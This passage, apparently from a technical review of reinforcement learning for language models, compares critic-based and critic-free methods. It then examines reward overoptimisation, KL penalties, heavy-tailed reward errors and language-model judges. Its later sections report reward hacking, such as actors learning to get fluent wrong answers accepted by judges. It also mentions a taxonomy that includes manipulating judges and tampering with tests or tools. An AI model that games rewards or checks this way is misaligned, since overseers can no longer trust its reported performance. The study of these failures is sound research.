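Comparing methods by number of updates can leave out some of the responses they used. A critic trained before the actor needs extra responses for that training, and critic-free methods often discard responses. The MiniCPM RL Team, which trained a 2-billion-parameter model on mathematics with GRPO, discarded 55–70% of its groups because all eight responses in each had earned the same reward. At 60%, the actor has to generate 320 responses for every 128 used in an update.

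Almost all the comparisons below use verifiable rewards.

### What a larger group adds

With a group of K responses, RLOO's leave-one-out baseline averages K − 1 rewards. If rewards are 0 or 1 and the actor solves the prompt with probability p, the baseline has a variance of

p(1 − p) / (K − 1)

*Le Critique* uses this formula to argue that even very large groups would not make the group mean an adequate estimate. At p = 0.5, the variance is 0.25/7 ≈ 0.036 for a group of 8 and 0.25/15 ≈ 0.017 for a group of 16. Doubling the group therefore reduces the typical error (the square root of the variance) only from 0.19 to 0.13. With a fixed number of responses, it also halves the number of distinct prompts.

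The effect on the advantages is even smaller. Their variance drops by only about 7%, from 0.286 to 0.267, because most of it comes from the response's own reward.

A good critic could do better, because its baseline can change within a response. Suppose that halfway through, half the responses have an 80% chance of success and the rest have a 20% chance. A critic that could tell which were which would leave a variance of 0.16 for the tokens that follow, while even a perfect baseline for the prompt would leave 0.25. Critics that give nearly the same prediction throughout a response, as many do, would gain little.

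Larger groups also make each prompt's contribution to the update less noisy, because it is averaged over more responses. *Le Critique* points out that a method with a critic gets the same benefit if it also samples groups.

### Extra continuations instead of a critic

*VinePPO* (2024) proposed estimating the value of intermediate points in a response without training a critic. The actor generates several new continuations from each point, and their average reward is the value estimate. Because the current actor generates the continuations, the estimate can't lag behind it. *VinePPO* reported that PPO's trained critic was barely better than chance at ranking possible next steps, and that replacing it with these estimates gave better results on mathematics than PPO and critic-free baselines.

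*VinePPO*'s continuations require generating extra text. The amount grows with the number of continuations times the length of the response, according to *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of methods for assigning credit. Eight continuations from each of ten evenly spaced points would mean 80 extra texts for one response. If they all ended where the original did, they would contain as many tokens as 44 full responses. At a point with a true value of 0.5, an estimate from eight continuations would still have a typical error of 0.18. *VinePPO* can therefore learn more from each response it trains on without learning more from each token the actor generates.

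The survey adds that restarting from the text may not reproduce the exact state the model was in when it first wrote that text, so the estimate may be slightly off for the original response. For an agent, the training system would also have to restore files and other outside conditions at every restart point.

### A critic that reads only the prompt

*SPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead gives the critic a simpler task, which is to predict from the prompt alone the probability that the actor will solve it. Every token in the response then gets the same advantage, the reward minus that prediction. Like GRPO, this method does not identify which step mattered, but it needs only one response per prompt.

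They trained two DeepSeek models that already reasoned at length, and averaged the scores on five mathematics benchmarks:

| Method | 1.5-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 44.96 | 52.49 |
| PPO | 44.06 | 56.44 |
| RLOO | 46.15 | 57.02 |
| GRPO, 8 responses per prompt | 47.08 | 57.44 |
| SPPO | 48.06 | 58.11 |
| SPPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter critic | – | 58.56 |

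With a full-size critic, SPPO scores less than a point higher than GRPO, so its main gain is speed. The 7-billion-parameter model trained with SPPO reached its best score in about 22 hours. Wang and colleagues report a speed-up of 5.9 times over GRPO, which had to generate eight responses per prompt. SPPO used at most 78.7% of GPU memory with the small critic and 91.5% with the full-size critic, compared with 85.7% for GRPO.

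The critic was not very accurate. On 200 prompts, its predictions had a correlation of 0.64 with the actor's success rate over 64 attempts. It predicted about 0.5 for prompts the actor almost never solved and about 0.8 for those it almost always solved. A group mean is nearly exact in both cases, because the variance of the reward at success rate p is p(1 − p), which is close to zero. SPPO's speed therefore probably comes from updates that take less compute rather than from a better baseline.

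PPO's poor scores are harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues attribute them to a "tail effect", in which PPO's critic could tell correct responses from wrong ones only near the end of a response, where the advantages of correct responses then shrank towards zero. But an accurate critic should also produce small advantages once the answer is almost settled. The team also compared SPPO only with ordinary PPO, not with a repaired version such as VAPO.

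### Training while responses are still arriving

In ordinary training, the actor is updated only after a whole batch is complete. Agent tasks vary widely in length, so many GPUs may sit idle while the slowest attempts finish. Asynchronous training avoids this by running generation and training at the same time on separate GPUs. The drawback is stale data, since the actor may have changed several times by the time a long attempt is complete. If the generating GPUs load each new version of the actor as it appears, different parts of one response come from different versions.

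Sampling responses in groups makes them more stale, because a response that finishes early has to wait for the slowest one in its group while the actor keeps changing. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, therefore sampled one response per prompt, trained on it as soon as it arrived, and used a critic for the baseline. Their method, SAO, changes the limit on the actor and how the critic is trained.

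SAO limits updates to the actor using the probability that the generation software recorded when it wrote each token, because storing every past version of the actor would be impractical. It divides the token's current probability by the recorded one and ignores the token if the ratio is outside a fixed range, which was 0.7 to 6 for mathematics and 0.2 to 4 for coding. Unlike PPO's clip, this masking also blocks updates that would bring the ratio back into range. It therefore discards some useful corrections, but it protects against tokens generated by very outdated versions of the actor.

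Hou and colleagues made four changes to the critic's training:

- They pretrained the critic on far more data than usual, having found its poor early predictions to be a major bottleneck.
- They updated it twice for every update to the actor, so that it could keep up.
- They froze its attention layers, which relate tokens to one another, because these layers were the main source of large, unstable gradients.
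- They left tool output out of the advantage calculation.

The last change matters because an agent's history mixes the model's own tokens with text from outside, such as error messages. SAO connects the last token of one action directly to the first token of the next:

δ = r + γV(s_next) − V(s_last)

Here s_last is the history before the last token of the action, and s_next is the history before the next action begins, including the tool's reply. The credit for the action can therefore still depend on whether the reply was helpful, and the calculation leaves out only the critic's predictions inside the reply. SAO also counts the whole reply as one step, so a long reply reduces the weight on later residuals no more than a single token would. With λ at 0.999, a 5,000-token log would ordinarily reduce that weight to about 0.7%.

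SAO's λ also depends on the number of tokens, as in VAPO, but with α set to 1.5. About 51% of the final residual therefore reaches the first token, compared with 8% in BPCO. An experiment in *Le Critique* on a mixture of reasoning puzzles supports a setting close to SAO's, since a λ that kept about 40% of the final residual over 8,192 tokens gave clearly higher rewards than a λ of 1.

### How much of SAO's gain comes from the critic?

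Hou and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters and tested it on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. Both reinforcement-learning methods used 128 responses per update.

| Method | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 23.0 |
| GRPO with SAO's masking | 27.0 |
| SAO | 29.8 |

Because this GRPO run already had the masking, the 2.8-point difference reflects the critic and the single-response sampling. It amounts to 14 problems, and chance alone gives each score a standard error of about two points. The results on mathematics, where the model could run Python code, also include GRPO without masking:

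| Method | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME | HMMT November 2025 | IMOAnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 80.4 | 53.3 | 75.2 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 84.2 | 54.8 | 76.0 | 55.8 |
| GRPO with masking | 93.5 | 70.8 | 84.0 | 70.0 |
| SAO | 97.3 | 74.8 | 88.3 | 74.0 |

On average, masking added 11.9 points to GRPO, and the critic with single-response sampling added another 4.0. Plain GRPO collapsed after about 160 updates, and its scores were taken just before the collapse. Much of the benefit of masking was therefore that training could continue.

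SAO and GRPO with masking performed about equally well for the first 400 updates, or roughly 51,000 responses, after which SAO did better. In this experiment, the critic let the actor keep improving for longer but did not make it learn faster from each response early on, even though the critic had pretraining that the response count excludes.

However, single-response training needed the critic. When Hou and colleagues replaced it with the average of the last eight rewards for the same prompt, the model scored 79.8 on AIME and 55.3 on BeyondAIME, almost the same as before reinforcement learning. With the critic in place, updating it only once per actor update lowered the two scores to 95.0 and 69.8. Training all of the critic's layers lowered the AIME score to 90.6 but left BeyondAIME at 74.5. In a separate comparison after 400 updates, predicting a value at every token gave 89.8 on AIME,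 compared with 87.3 for one prediction per turn.

One experiment came closer to learning from user preferences. A language model judged the quality and style of the actor's writing, and the preferred style changed during training from cute to theatrical to classical. The actor adapted quickly after each change with SAO, but more slowly when the baseline was the average of the 128 most recent rewards, because that average still included rewards from the previous style. This favours a critic over one kind of running average, but a group method would also have had an up-to-date baseline if several responses per prompt had been available.

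Z.ai, where Hou and Li were interns, used SAO for the agent training of GLM-5.2. This open model has 750 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active for each token. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, also lists SAO among the techniques behind GLM-5.2 and its successor, GLM-5.3. The use of SAO in GLM-5.2 shows that a critic is practical at that scale, but Hou and colleagues do not compare SAO with GRPO on the large model.

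### The same method without a pretrained critic

Z.ai has not released SAO's pretrained critic. *Li2SAO* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) tested how well the method works without it. Its version, LiSAO, starts the critic as a copy of the actor and trains it alone for only ten steps. The paper compared LiSAO with GRPO on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, using 128 responses per update for both. Scores are averaged over three years of the AIME.

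| Task and method | After 100 updates | After 500 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics in text, GRPO | 35.1 | 63.6 |
| Mathematics in text, LiSAO | 25.2 | 61.9 |
| Mathematics with Python, GRPO | 51.4 | 61.8 |
| Mathematics with Python, LiSAO | 45.4 | 63.2 |

GRPO learned more from the first 12,800 responses on both tasks. After 64,000, it was still ahead on text-only reasoning, but LiSAO had overtaken it on tool use. Bai and colleagues suggest that a critic helps more when a response contains distinct decisions, such as a plan, a tool call and a later mistake, because the critic can assign different credit to each decision.

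They blame the slow start on the untrained critic. When the actor began to learn, the critic's explained variance was about −3 on text and −5 on tool use, and it reached zero at about step 30 and step 36 respectively. This explanation fits the tool-use run, where LiSAO was behind from the beginning. But on text, LiSAO fell behind only after about step 50, when explained variance was already positive.

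A positive explained variance may not be enough, because it only means the critic beats one constant for the whole batch, while GRPO has a separate baseline for each prompt. If the actor solves half the prompts 90% of the time and the rest 10%, a leave-one-out baseline with eight responses has an explained variance of about 0.59. A critic that scores 0.2 would be a noisier baseline than that.

The tool-use result is also weaker evidence for the critic because LiSAO used SAO's masking and GRPO did not. In Hou and colleagues' experiments, masking alone raised scores by far more than the 1.4 points by which LiSAO beat GRPO on tool use. On SWE-Bench Verified, LiSAO beat GRPO by 0.8 points with one 30-billion-parameter model and 0.4 points with another, differences of four problems and two problems. GSPO, a critic-free method that measures probability ratios over whole responses, did slightly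 better than LiSAO with both models.

LiSAO's advantage in training time is clearer. Each run in the next table covers the same 64,000 responses on eight GPUs. Li²SAO, Bai and colleagues' improved method, starts with groups of responses and later switches to single ones.

| Method | GPUs for training and generation | Hours, text only | Hours, tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 4 and 4 | 51.5 | 48.7 |
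| GRPO | 2 and 6 | 36.4 | 39.6 |
| LiSAO | 4 and 4 | 31.8 | 35.5 |
| Li²SAO | 4 and 4 | 28.9 | 33.1 |

With the same division of GPUs, LiSAO took 38% less time than GRPO on text. Giving GRPO more GPUs for generation cut the difference to 13%. The actor also trained on fresher data with single responses. In the Li²SAO run, staleness dropped sharply at the switch, which suggests that the sampling was responsible rather than the critic.

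### Combining a critic with a group mean

Li²SAO starts with groups of eight responses. During this phase, the critic learns to predict each reward minus the group's mean. If it predicted the reward itself, it could reduce its loss just by learning which prompts are easy, without telling good responses from bad ones. An extra loss trains it to rank successful responses above failed ones. Training switches permanently to single responses once the critic passes tests of prediction and ranking, or after 150 updates at the latest.

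After 500 updates, Li²SAO scored 67.0 on text-only mathematics and 64.6 with Python, better than both GRPO and LiSAO. But it was already 7.4 points ahead of GRPO on text-only mathematics after 100 updates, and the critic had no influence on the actor until the switch at update 142. Before the switch, the actor learned from the same kind of group advantages as in GRPO. The critic therefore can't explain the early lead, which most likely came from the masking or chance.

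TETHER, a method in *Le Critique*, blends the two baselines instead of switching:

baseline = (1 − ρ) × average reward of the other responses + ρ × V(sₜ)

The weight ρ (rho) starts at 0, so the actor at first relies on the group alone. After each batch, the training program calculates which weight would have predicted the rewards best and moves ρ towards it for the next batch. Because the weight comes from earlier batches, a response's own reward never affects its baseline.

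*Le Critique* tested this on models with 4 billion parameters, with two or three runs per task. TETHER beat an ordinary critic on all four tasks. It did better than the group mean on mixed reasoning puzzles and formal proofs, about as well on predicting the inputs and outputs of programs, and worse on Sudoku. The Sudoku task took many turns, so a critic does not always do better on multi-turn problems. A critic given the solved grid did much better on Sudoku. On the program task, the best baseline was a critic given the other three responses in the group and their rewards. All the methods used the same number of responses, but those with a critic used more computation.

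EVPO, the method by Pan and colleagues, uses explained variance to choose between a critic and a batch average at every update. They prove that zero is the right threshold, and it also worked best among the thresholds they tried. The proof assumes that the true explained variance is known, but training has to estimate it from one batch. EVPO also has to keep the critic in memory during updates that don't use it. *V0.5* combines a general value model, trained beforehand, with a few sampled responses, so it doesn't need to train a critic alongside the actor. The paper reports improvements of more than 10% over GRPO and DAPO on mathematics.

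The MiniCPM RL Team kept GRPO's groups and added a critic to give different tokens different credit. With this recipe, called JustRL II, the model reached 81% on the 2025 AIME after 334 updates. The run without a critic peaked at 74% around update 154 and then stopped improving, while its responses grew from about 30,000 tokens to nearly 50,000. The team describes the two runs as using the same data and computation, but it also describes a GRPO baseline with the same 74% plateau that trained on about 100,000 unfiltered problems. According to *JustRL II base model*, the new recipe used 32,412 problems, after the team had checked the answers and removed problems the model always solved. If the 74% comes from the unfiltered run, cleaner data may explain part of the gain. JustRL II still discards groups with identical rewards, so it wastes the responses in them.

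### Cheaper critics

A smaller critic uses less memory, and AsyPPO, a method from Liu and colleagues, uses several small critics and gets extra information from how much they agree. Each critic trains on a different set of prompts, so their errors are less likely to coincide. When the critics agree about a token, AsyPPO leaves it out of the actor's update, on the grounds that there is little left to learn from it. When they disagree strongly, it removes the usual bonus for keeping the choice of token random, to avoid encouraging pointless exploration. Liu and colleagues report gains over ordinary PPO of more than 6% for a 4-billion-parameter model and about 3% for 8- and 14-billion-parameter models.

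Liang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *SAPO*, removed the separate critic by having the actor predict values itself. They reserve two entries in the actor's vocabulary that it can never write, and use the difference between their scores as the prediction. On simulated household tasks and online shopping, this matched PPO's success rate with one attempt per task, while using 24.8% less peak memory and 23.1% less time per update. Learning to predict values may interfere with learning to act, since both change the same parameters. They found that training worked better when they scaled the values down, which they think disturbs the language model less.

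## How does a reward get overoptimised, and does a KL penalty prevent it?

An actor that learns quickly from a reward also learns quickly from the reward's errors. These are rare in a checker for mathematics but common in a reward model trained on human comparisons. RLHF usually guards against them with a KL penalty, which penalises the actor for moving away from the reference model.

### The gold-reward experiment

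Measuring overoptimisation with people is expensive, because they would have to judge many responses at every stage of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced them with a "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT, and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The team used up to 90,000 of these labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then used PPO to train a 1.2-billion-parameter actor on the proxy's score, in most runs with no KL penalty, while tracking the gold score.

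The gold reward rose, levelled off and then fell, while the proxy reward went on rising. One formula fitted the gold curves well:

R(d) = d (a − b log d), where d = √KL

R is the gain in gold reward over the starting model, and KL is the divergence of the actor from that model. The constants a and b are fitted to the data. For PPO, the same a could be used for every proxy size, while b shrank as the proxy grew. A larger reward model therefore mainly let the actor move further from the starting model before the proxy's errors began to lower the gold reward. The formula is purely empirical, and it cannot be right very close to the starting model, where its slope is infinite.

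More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 the proxies were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, while training on the same comparisons four times had no effect. The size of the actor mattered less than expected. An actor with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than the smaller one and gained less, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

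### Where the gold reward peaks

The slope of the curve is

dR/dd = a − b log d − b

and it is zero when

log d* = a/b − 1

Substituting d* into the formula gives a maximum gain of b × d*. With the invented constants a = 1 and b = 0.4, log d* is 1.5, so d* is about 4.5, the KL divergence at the peak is about 20 and the gain is about 1.8. If a better reward model lowered b to 0.35, the peak would move to a divergence of about 41 and the gain would rise to about 2.2.

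The formula also shows how much gain is lost by stopping at the wrong time. At c times the best distance, the actor has c(1 − log c) of the maximum gain, whatever a and b are. Stopping too early loses less than stopping too late. The actor has 85% of the maximum gain at half the best distance, which is a quarter of the divergence, but 61% at twice the best distance and none at about 2.7 times.

### The KL penalty as early stopping

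Gao and colleagues then varied the KL penalty. At any given divergence, actors trained with a penalty had a higher proxy reward than those without one, but no higher gold reward. The penalty only made the gold reward settle earlier on the same curve. They compare this to early stopping and warn that the result could be sensitive to the training settings.

In this experiment the penalty limited how far the actor moved, but did not make that movement any more useful. The limit helps if it is near the peak in gold reward. Real training has no gold reward to show where that peak is, so the penalty can hold the actor back too soon or let it go too far.

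A limit found with one method does not carry over to another either. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for a thousand responses. PPO needed far more divergence than best-of-n for a similar improvement. The two methods looked much more similar when the team plotted gold reward against proxy reward, although PPO's gold reward peaked higher.

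### The policy a KL penalty aims for

The penalised objective has an exact solution. For a single prompt, training maximises

Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

where both sums cover all possible responses y. Now define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp( R(y)/β ) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging this for π_ref and substituting it into the objective leaves

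β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is never positive, so the best policy is π*. Its probability for each response is proportional to the reference model's probability times exp(r/β), where r is the response's reward.

Suppose the reference model gives an odd response 1% of the time and an ordinary one otherwise, and the reward model scores the odd one a point higher. With β at 0.5, the odds of the odd response are multiplied by exp(2), or about 7.4, and its probability rises to 7%. With β at 0.1, the factor is about 22,000 and the probability is 99.6%. InstructGPT's β of 0.02 would give a factor of exp(50). With a β that small, the actor's behaviour depends heavily on how long training runs, because the optimum itself gives little protection against overoptimisation.

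If the reward R is the true value V plus an error X, then the term exp(R/β) in the formula equals exp(V/β) × exp(X/β), so an extra point of error changes a response's odds by the same factor as an extra point of true value.

### Setting a limit instead of a price

It is hard to guess which β will produce a given divergence. The alternative is to choose a limit, K, and maximise reward subject to KL ≤ K. The Lagrangian for this problem is

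E(R) − β (KL − K)

and β is now a Lagrange multiplier. A simple way to adjust it after each batch is

new β = β × ( 1 + κ (KL − K)/K )

where κ (kappa) is a small step size. If K is 10, the measured divergence is 12 and κ is 0.1, β rises by 2%. If the divergence is 8, β falls by 2%. Ziegler and colleagues already adjusted β to hold the divergence near a target in their 2019 experiments, which makes this the oldest and simplest Lagrange multiplier in RLHF. It controls distance very directly, but the rule lowers β whenever the actor is below the target, so the actor tends to use up the whole allowance whether or not the last part of it improves anything.

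How large should K be? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, tie the answer to the number of comparisons, M, behind the reward model. In their theory the gain in gold reward grows roughly as

√( min( log M, K ) )

If response quality is normally distributed, the best of n independent responses is about √(2 log n) standard deviations above average. A dataset of M comparisons contains at most 2M different responses, so it can't help find one much better than the best of those. Once the divergence K passes about log M, the dataset provides no information to guide further divergence.

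Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, and it explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. Returns to data are slow, since going from 10,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by only 17%. But they used best-of-n and a method that reweights responses by their proxy score, not PPO. PPO needs much more divergence for the same improvement, so log M is a poor choice of divergence limit for a PPO run.

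### When reward errors have heavy tails

The simplest kind of reward error is noise that has nothing to do with quality. Gao and colleagues show that if quality and noise are independent and normally distributed, each extra point of proxy reward brings

Var(V) / ( Var(V) + Var(X) )

points of gold reward on average. With equal variances, half of every point is real. The gold reward grows more slowly than the proxy, but it never falls. The fall in their experiments must come from something else, and they mostly blame responses unlike any the proxy saw in training. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for instance, the proxy may go on rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

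In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study the case where very large errors in the proxy reward are too common. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a value x shrinks more slowly than any exponential in x. They prove that if the proxy reward of the reference model's responses is heavy-tailed, some policy has an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

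A policy can gain reward with little divergence by producing an extreme response very occasionally. Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t². Errors above 10,000 then occur once in 100 million responses. A policy that produces them once in 1,000 responses gains at least 10 points of average reward, at a divergence of about 0.01. A policy that produces errors above a million once in 100,000 responses also gains at least 10 points, at a divergence of only about 0.00015. If the chance of an error above t were e^−t, the same gain would require a divergence close to 10, however high the threshold.

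People would get almost no benefit, because the extreme responses are so rare and the policy otherwise behaves like the reference model. When true utility is light-tailed, the average utility of such policies approaches a level no higher than the reference model's, while their proxy reward grows without limit. The opposite result holds under stronger assumptions. If utility and error are both light-tailed and independent, and utility has no upper bound, lowering β makes the optimal policy's true utility arbitrarily high.

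The first result shows that bad policies exist under a strict KL limit, but not that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would both grow. They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found little sign of them. One model's scores on 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model were roughly normally distributed. A search for token sequences with extreme scores found one so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would add about 13 units of divergence and only about 0.02 points of reward. However, the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts. Real errors are also probably not independent of quality, so the reassuring theorem does not strictly apply. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF works as well as it does.

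### Runaway scores

In practice, the actor usually exploits a more ordinary weakness. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) reports "pattern collapse" in a 7-billion-parameter model trained with plain PPO. The reward scores drifted upwards and developed a long tail, but people and GPT-4 did not find the responses any better. The training losses looked healthy throughout. Response length, KL divergence from the starting model, and perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable the text is to the model) were better warning signs. Collapsed models wrote longer and more predictable text.

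Part of the problem was the reward models. In the Chinese test data, their scores differed most from human judgements on long answers with made-up facts. In the English data, the reward model gave low scores to answers that said information was missing and high scores to confident but wrong answers.

Zheng and colleagues standardised the rewards and clipped them to a narrow range. This steadied training for a while, but the warning signs kept rising, so they expected a collapse later. A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.05 gave lasting stability, and they call it critical. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty made no difference to the gold reward, but they compared actors at the same divergence. Zheng and colleagues compared them after the same number of steps, when an actor without a penalty had diverged much further.

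### Scores that are too close together

A reward model can also be hard to learn from because its scores barely differ. Reward models are usually tested on accuracy, the share of response pairs they rank correctly. If a model always scores the better response 0.501 and the worse one 0.500, its accuracy is perfect, but the actor gets hardly any signal.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, turn this into a theorem about reward variance, meaning the variance of the scores across an actor's own responses to a prompt. The time it takes to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as

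( reward variance )^(−1/3)

Cutting the variance to a thousandth makes this minimum time ten times longer. Razin and colleagues also prove that, for a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every response, a perfectly accurate reward model can raise the true reward arbitrarily more slowly than one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. Variance also depends on the actor, so a reward model that suits one language model may be useless for another. The theory assumes exact gradients and tiny steps, but they found the same pattern in experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters. In some runs, training on a proxy with more variance gave better results than training on the true reward.

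Low variance in reward scores becomes more likely as training goes on. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, observed that the actor's responses to a prompt grow more alike, and a fixed reward model then gives them nearly identical scores. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, would enlarge the small differences that remain, including any noise. Huang and colleagues instead feed the actor's internal activations into the reward model and keep training a small part of it, partly to spread the scores out. Adding this method to RLOO raised the win rate on a chat benchmark by 5.2 to 8.0 points. However, the training pairs are selected using the reward model's own highest and lowest scores, so they add no new information about what people prefer.

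### Bounded rewards and a steadier critic

A bounded reward rules out heavy tails, and it may also help the critic. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, replace the reward model's score r with

σ( r − r_ref )

where r_ref is the score of a response from the reference model to the same prompt. As in reward-model training, the logistic function σ turns the gap into the probability that a person would prefer the actor's response. They call the method Preference as Reward, or PAR. Raising the lead from 0 to 2 adds 0.38 to the reward, but going from 4 to 6 adds less than 0.02, so the actor has little reason to chase extreme scores.

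The reward model's predicted preference tracked the verdicts of a separate judge, the language model DeepSeek-V3, up to about 0.8 and became unreliable above that. PAR is designed to lower the reward variance where scores are high, so it slows learning where the reward model is least trustworthy. It can't correct a wrong preference, because it never changes which of two responses to a prompt scores higher when both are compared with the same reference response.

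The argument about the critic is that very large rewards make returns more variable and so harder to predict, and that the critic's errors then cause oversized updates to the actor. In the experiments, the critic's loss was smaller and steadier with PAR. PAR would also provide the known reward range that BPCO's critic needs, although that range would not include the KL penalties.

Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters, with PPO for one pass through a preference dataset. DeepSeek-V3 compared each trained model's responses with those of the model before reinforcement learning, adjusting for length. The model trained on raw scores won 0.1% of the comparisons, despite a small KL penalty during training, and the one trained with PAR won 70.8%. Rescaling rewards to between 0 and 1 by their running minimum and maximum gave 67.0%, so most of the benefit may come from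 bounding the reward rather than from the shape of PAR's curve.

The failures were easy to spot. When asked to compare the price of a Caribbean holiday with a trip to Las Vegas, one actor described beaches and snorkelling at length but gave no prices. Raising the coefficient of the KL penalty from 0.01 to 0.1 also helped, lowering the proxy reward and improving the win rate. PAR did little to improve the best checkpoint of a run. It mainly kept the actor near its best for longer, so the choice of when to stop mattered less.

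### Judges that accept wrong answers

Many newer systems use a language model as a judge in place of a trained reward model. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) tested such a judge on school mathematics, where the answers are known. The judge received the problem and the actor's solution, but no reference answer, and estimated whether the solution was correct. GRPO trained the actor on this estimate with no KL penalty. The table tracks a Qwen actor with 0.5 billion parameters, which solved 33% of the test problems at the start of training.

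| Judge | Answers accepted at the start (%) | Accepted after 150 steps (%) | Correct after 150 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1 billion parameters | 62 | 100 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 68 | 100 | 9 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 57 | 91 | 25 |
| OLMo-2, 7 billion | 59 | 94 | 21 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 60 | 88 | 30 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 47 | 58 | 33 |

With the judge's reward, accuracy stayed flat or fell from early on, without the clear initial improvement seen in the gold-reward experiment. Training on the true answers didn't detectably improve this small actor either, so its own limitations partly explain its lack of progress, but they can't explain a drop to 2%. For an actor with 1.5 billion parameters, training on the true answers raised accuracy by 5.4 points, while none of the five judges tested with it produced a clear gain.

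Across twelve pairs of actor and judge, the share of wrong answers that the actor learned to get accepted tended to be lower when the judge was initially better at telling right from wrong (correlation −0.69). The wrong answers were often fluent and nearly correct. In one, the actor worked out every earlier step correctly but then added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted it.

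A judge can have a weakness that the actor never exploits. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) points out that training can reinforce a pattern only if the actor produces it and the judge rewards it. Before training, only 19 of 174,760 sampled responses matched any of 14 known kinds of exploit. At that rate, about one in every 18 batches of 512 responses would contain an exploit. Under the formula for π*, a response with a tiny reference probability needs a very large reward to become common. In actual training, the actor also has to produce that response at least once.

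*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sorts exploits into four levels: surface features such as length and flattery, reasoning that looks valid but isn't, manipulation of the judge, and tampering with tests or tools, which also affects verifiable rewards. *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, found that training with GRPO produced a rise and fall like the one in the gold-reward experiment. It attributes the fall partly to a change in the kind of output the model gave, rather than only to lost ability.

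### Does a critic make overoptimisation worse?

These GRPO results show that overoptimisation does not need a critic. In theory, too, the actor optimises the same flawed reward with or without a critic, because the formula for π* does not contain one and a critic used purely as a baseline leaves the average update unchanged. A critic can change how fast the actor increases that reward and how far it diverges from the reference model in the process, and a bad critic can make training collapse.

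No published study seems to compare PPO with a critic-free method under a gold reward. Gao and colleagues used PPO for all their reinforcement-learning runs. The closest evidence is in the second half of Fu and colleagues' reward-shaping study, where they trained four models on conversations labelled for helpfulness. They used PPO, GRPO and A2C (an older actor-critic method without PPO's clip), and GPT-5-nano judged the responses. The table covers training on raw scores. In it, "overoptimised" means the proxy reward rose while the win rate fell, and "collapsed" means both fell sharply.

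| Starting model | PPO | A2C | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | Overoptimised | Overoptimised, then collapsed | Slightly overoptimised late on |
| Gemma2-9B | Overoptimised, then collapsed | Overoptimised, then collapsed | Slightly overoptimised late on |
| Llama3.1-8B | Overoptimised, then collapsed | Stable | Overoptimised |
| Qwen3-4B | Stable | Stable | Stable |

Overoptimisation occurred with and without a critic. On Llama, the win rate of GRPO, which has no critic, fell from about 68% to 52% while its proxy reward kept rising. With PAR, the win rate still fell, but only to about 62%. Training collapsed only in methods with a critic. This is consistent with a critic adding a way for training to fail but not causing the overoptimisation.

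This comparison is rough, though. GRPO's learning rate on Llama was ten times PPO's, which alone could explain faster overoptimisation. On Gemma2-9B, the two actors had the same learning rate, and PPO's win rate fell to zero while GRPO's declined only slightly. But GRPO sampled five responses per prompt, and PPO's critic started as a copy of the reward model with no value pretraining, as in the failed runs on long reasoning tasks. PPO might not have collapsed with a repaired critic. A fair test would train both methods on the same proxy and compare their gold rewards at equal proxy reward as well as at equal divergence, since their divergence may grow at different rates.

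## Can training stop each reward at the point where it ceases to help?

A KL penalty limits how far the actor moves, but it does not cap how high a reward can go. If a developer knew the proxy reward at which the gold reward peaks, training could aim for that value. Stopping the run there might be enough with one reward, but when there are several, they tend to reach their best values at different times, so no single stopping point suits them all.

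Developers often combine several rewards, such as one for helpfulness and one for safety, in a weighted sum. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) believe their paper, *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, is the first to study overoptimisation in such sums. They point out that good weights are hard to find and depend on how long training lasts, and that the sum hides which reward is rising. They propose finding each reward's proxy point, the value beyond which raising that reward lowers the gold reward, and using constraints to hold the reward there.

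### Finding the proxy points

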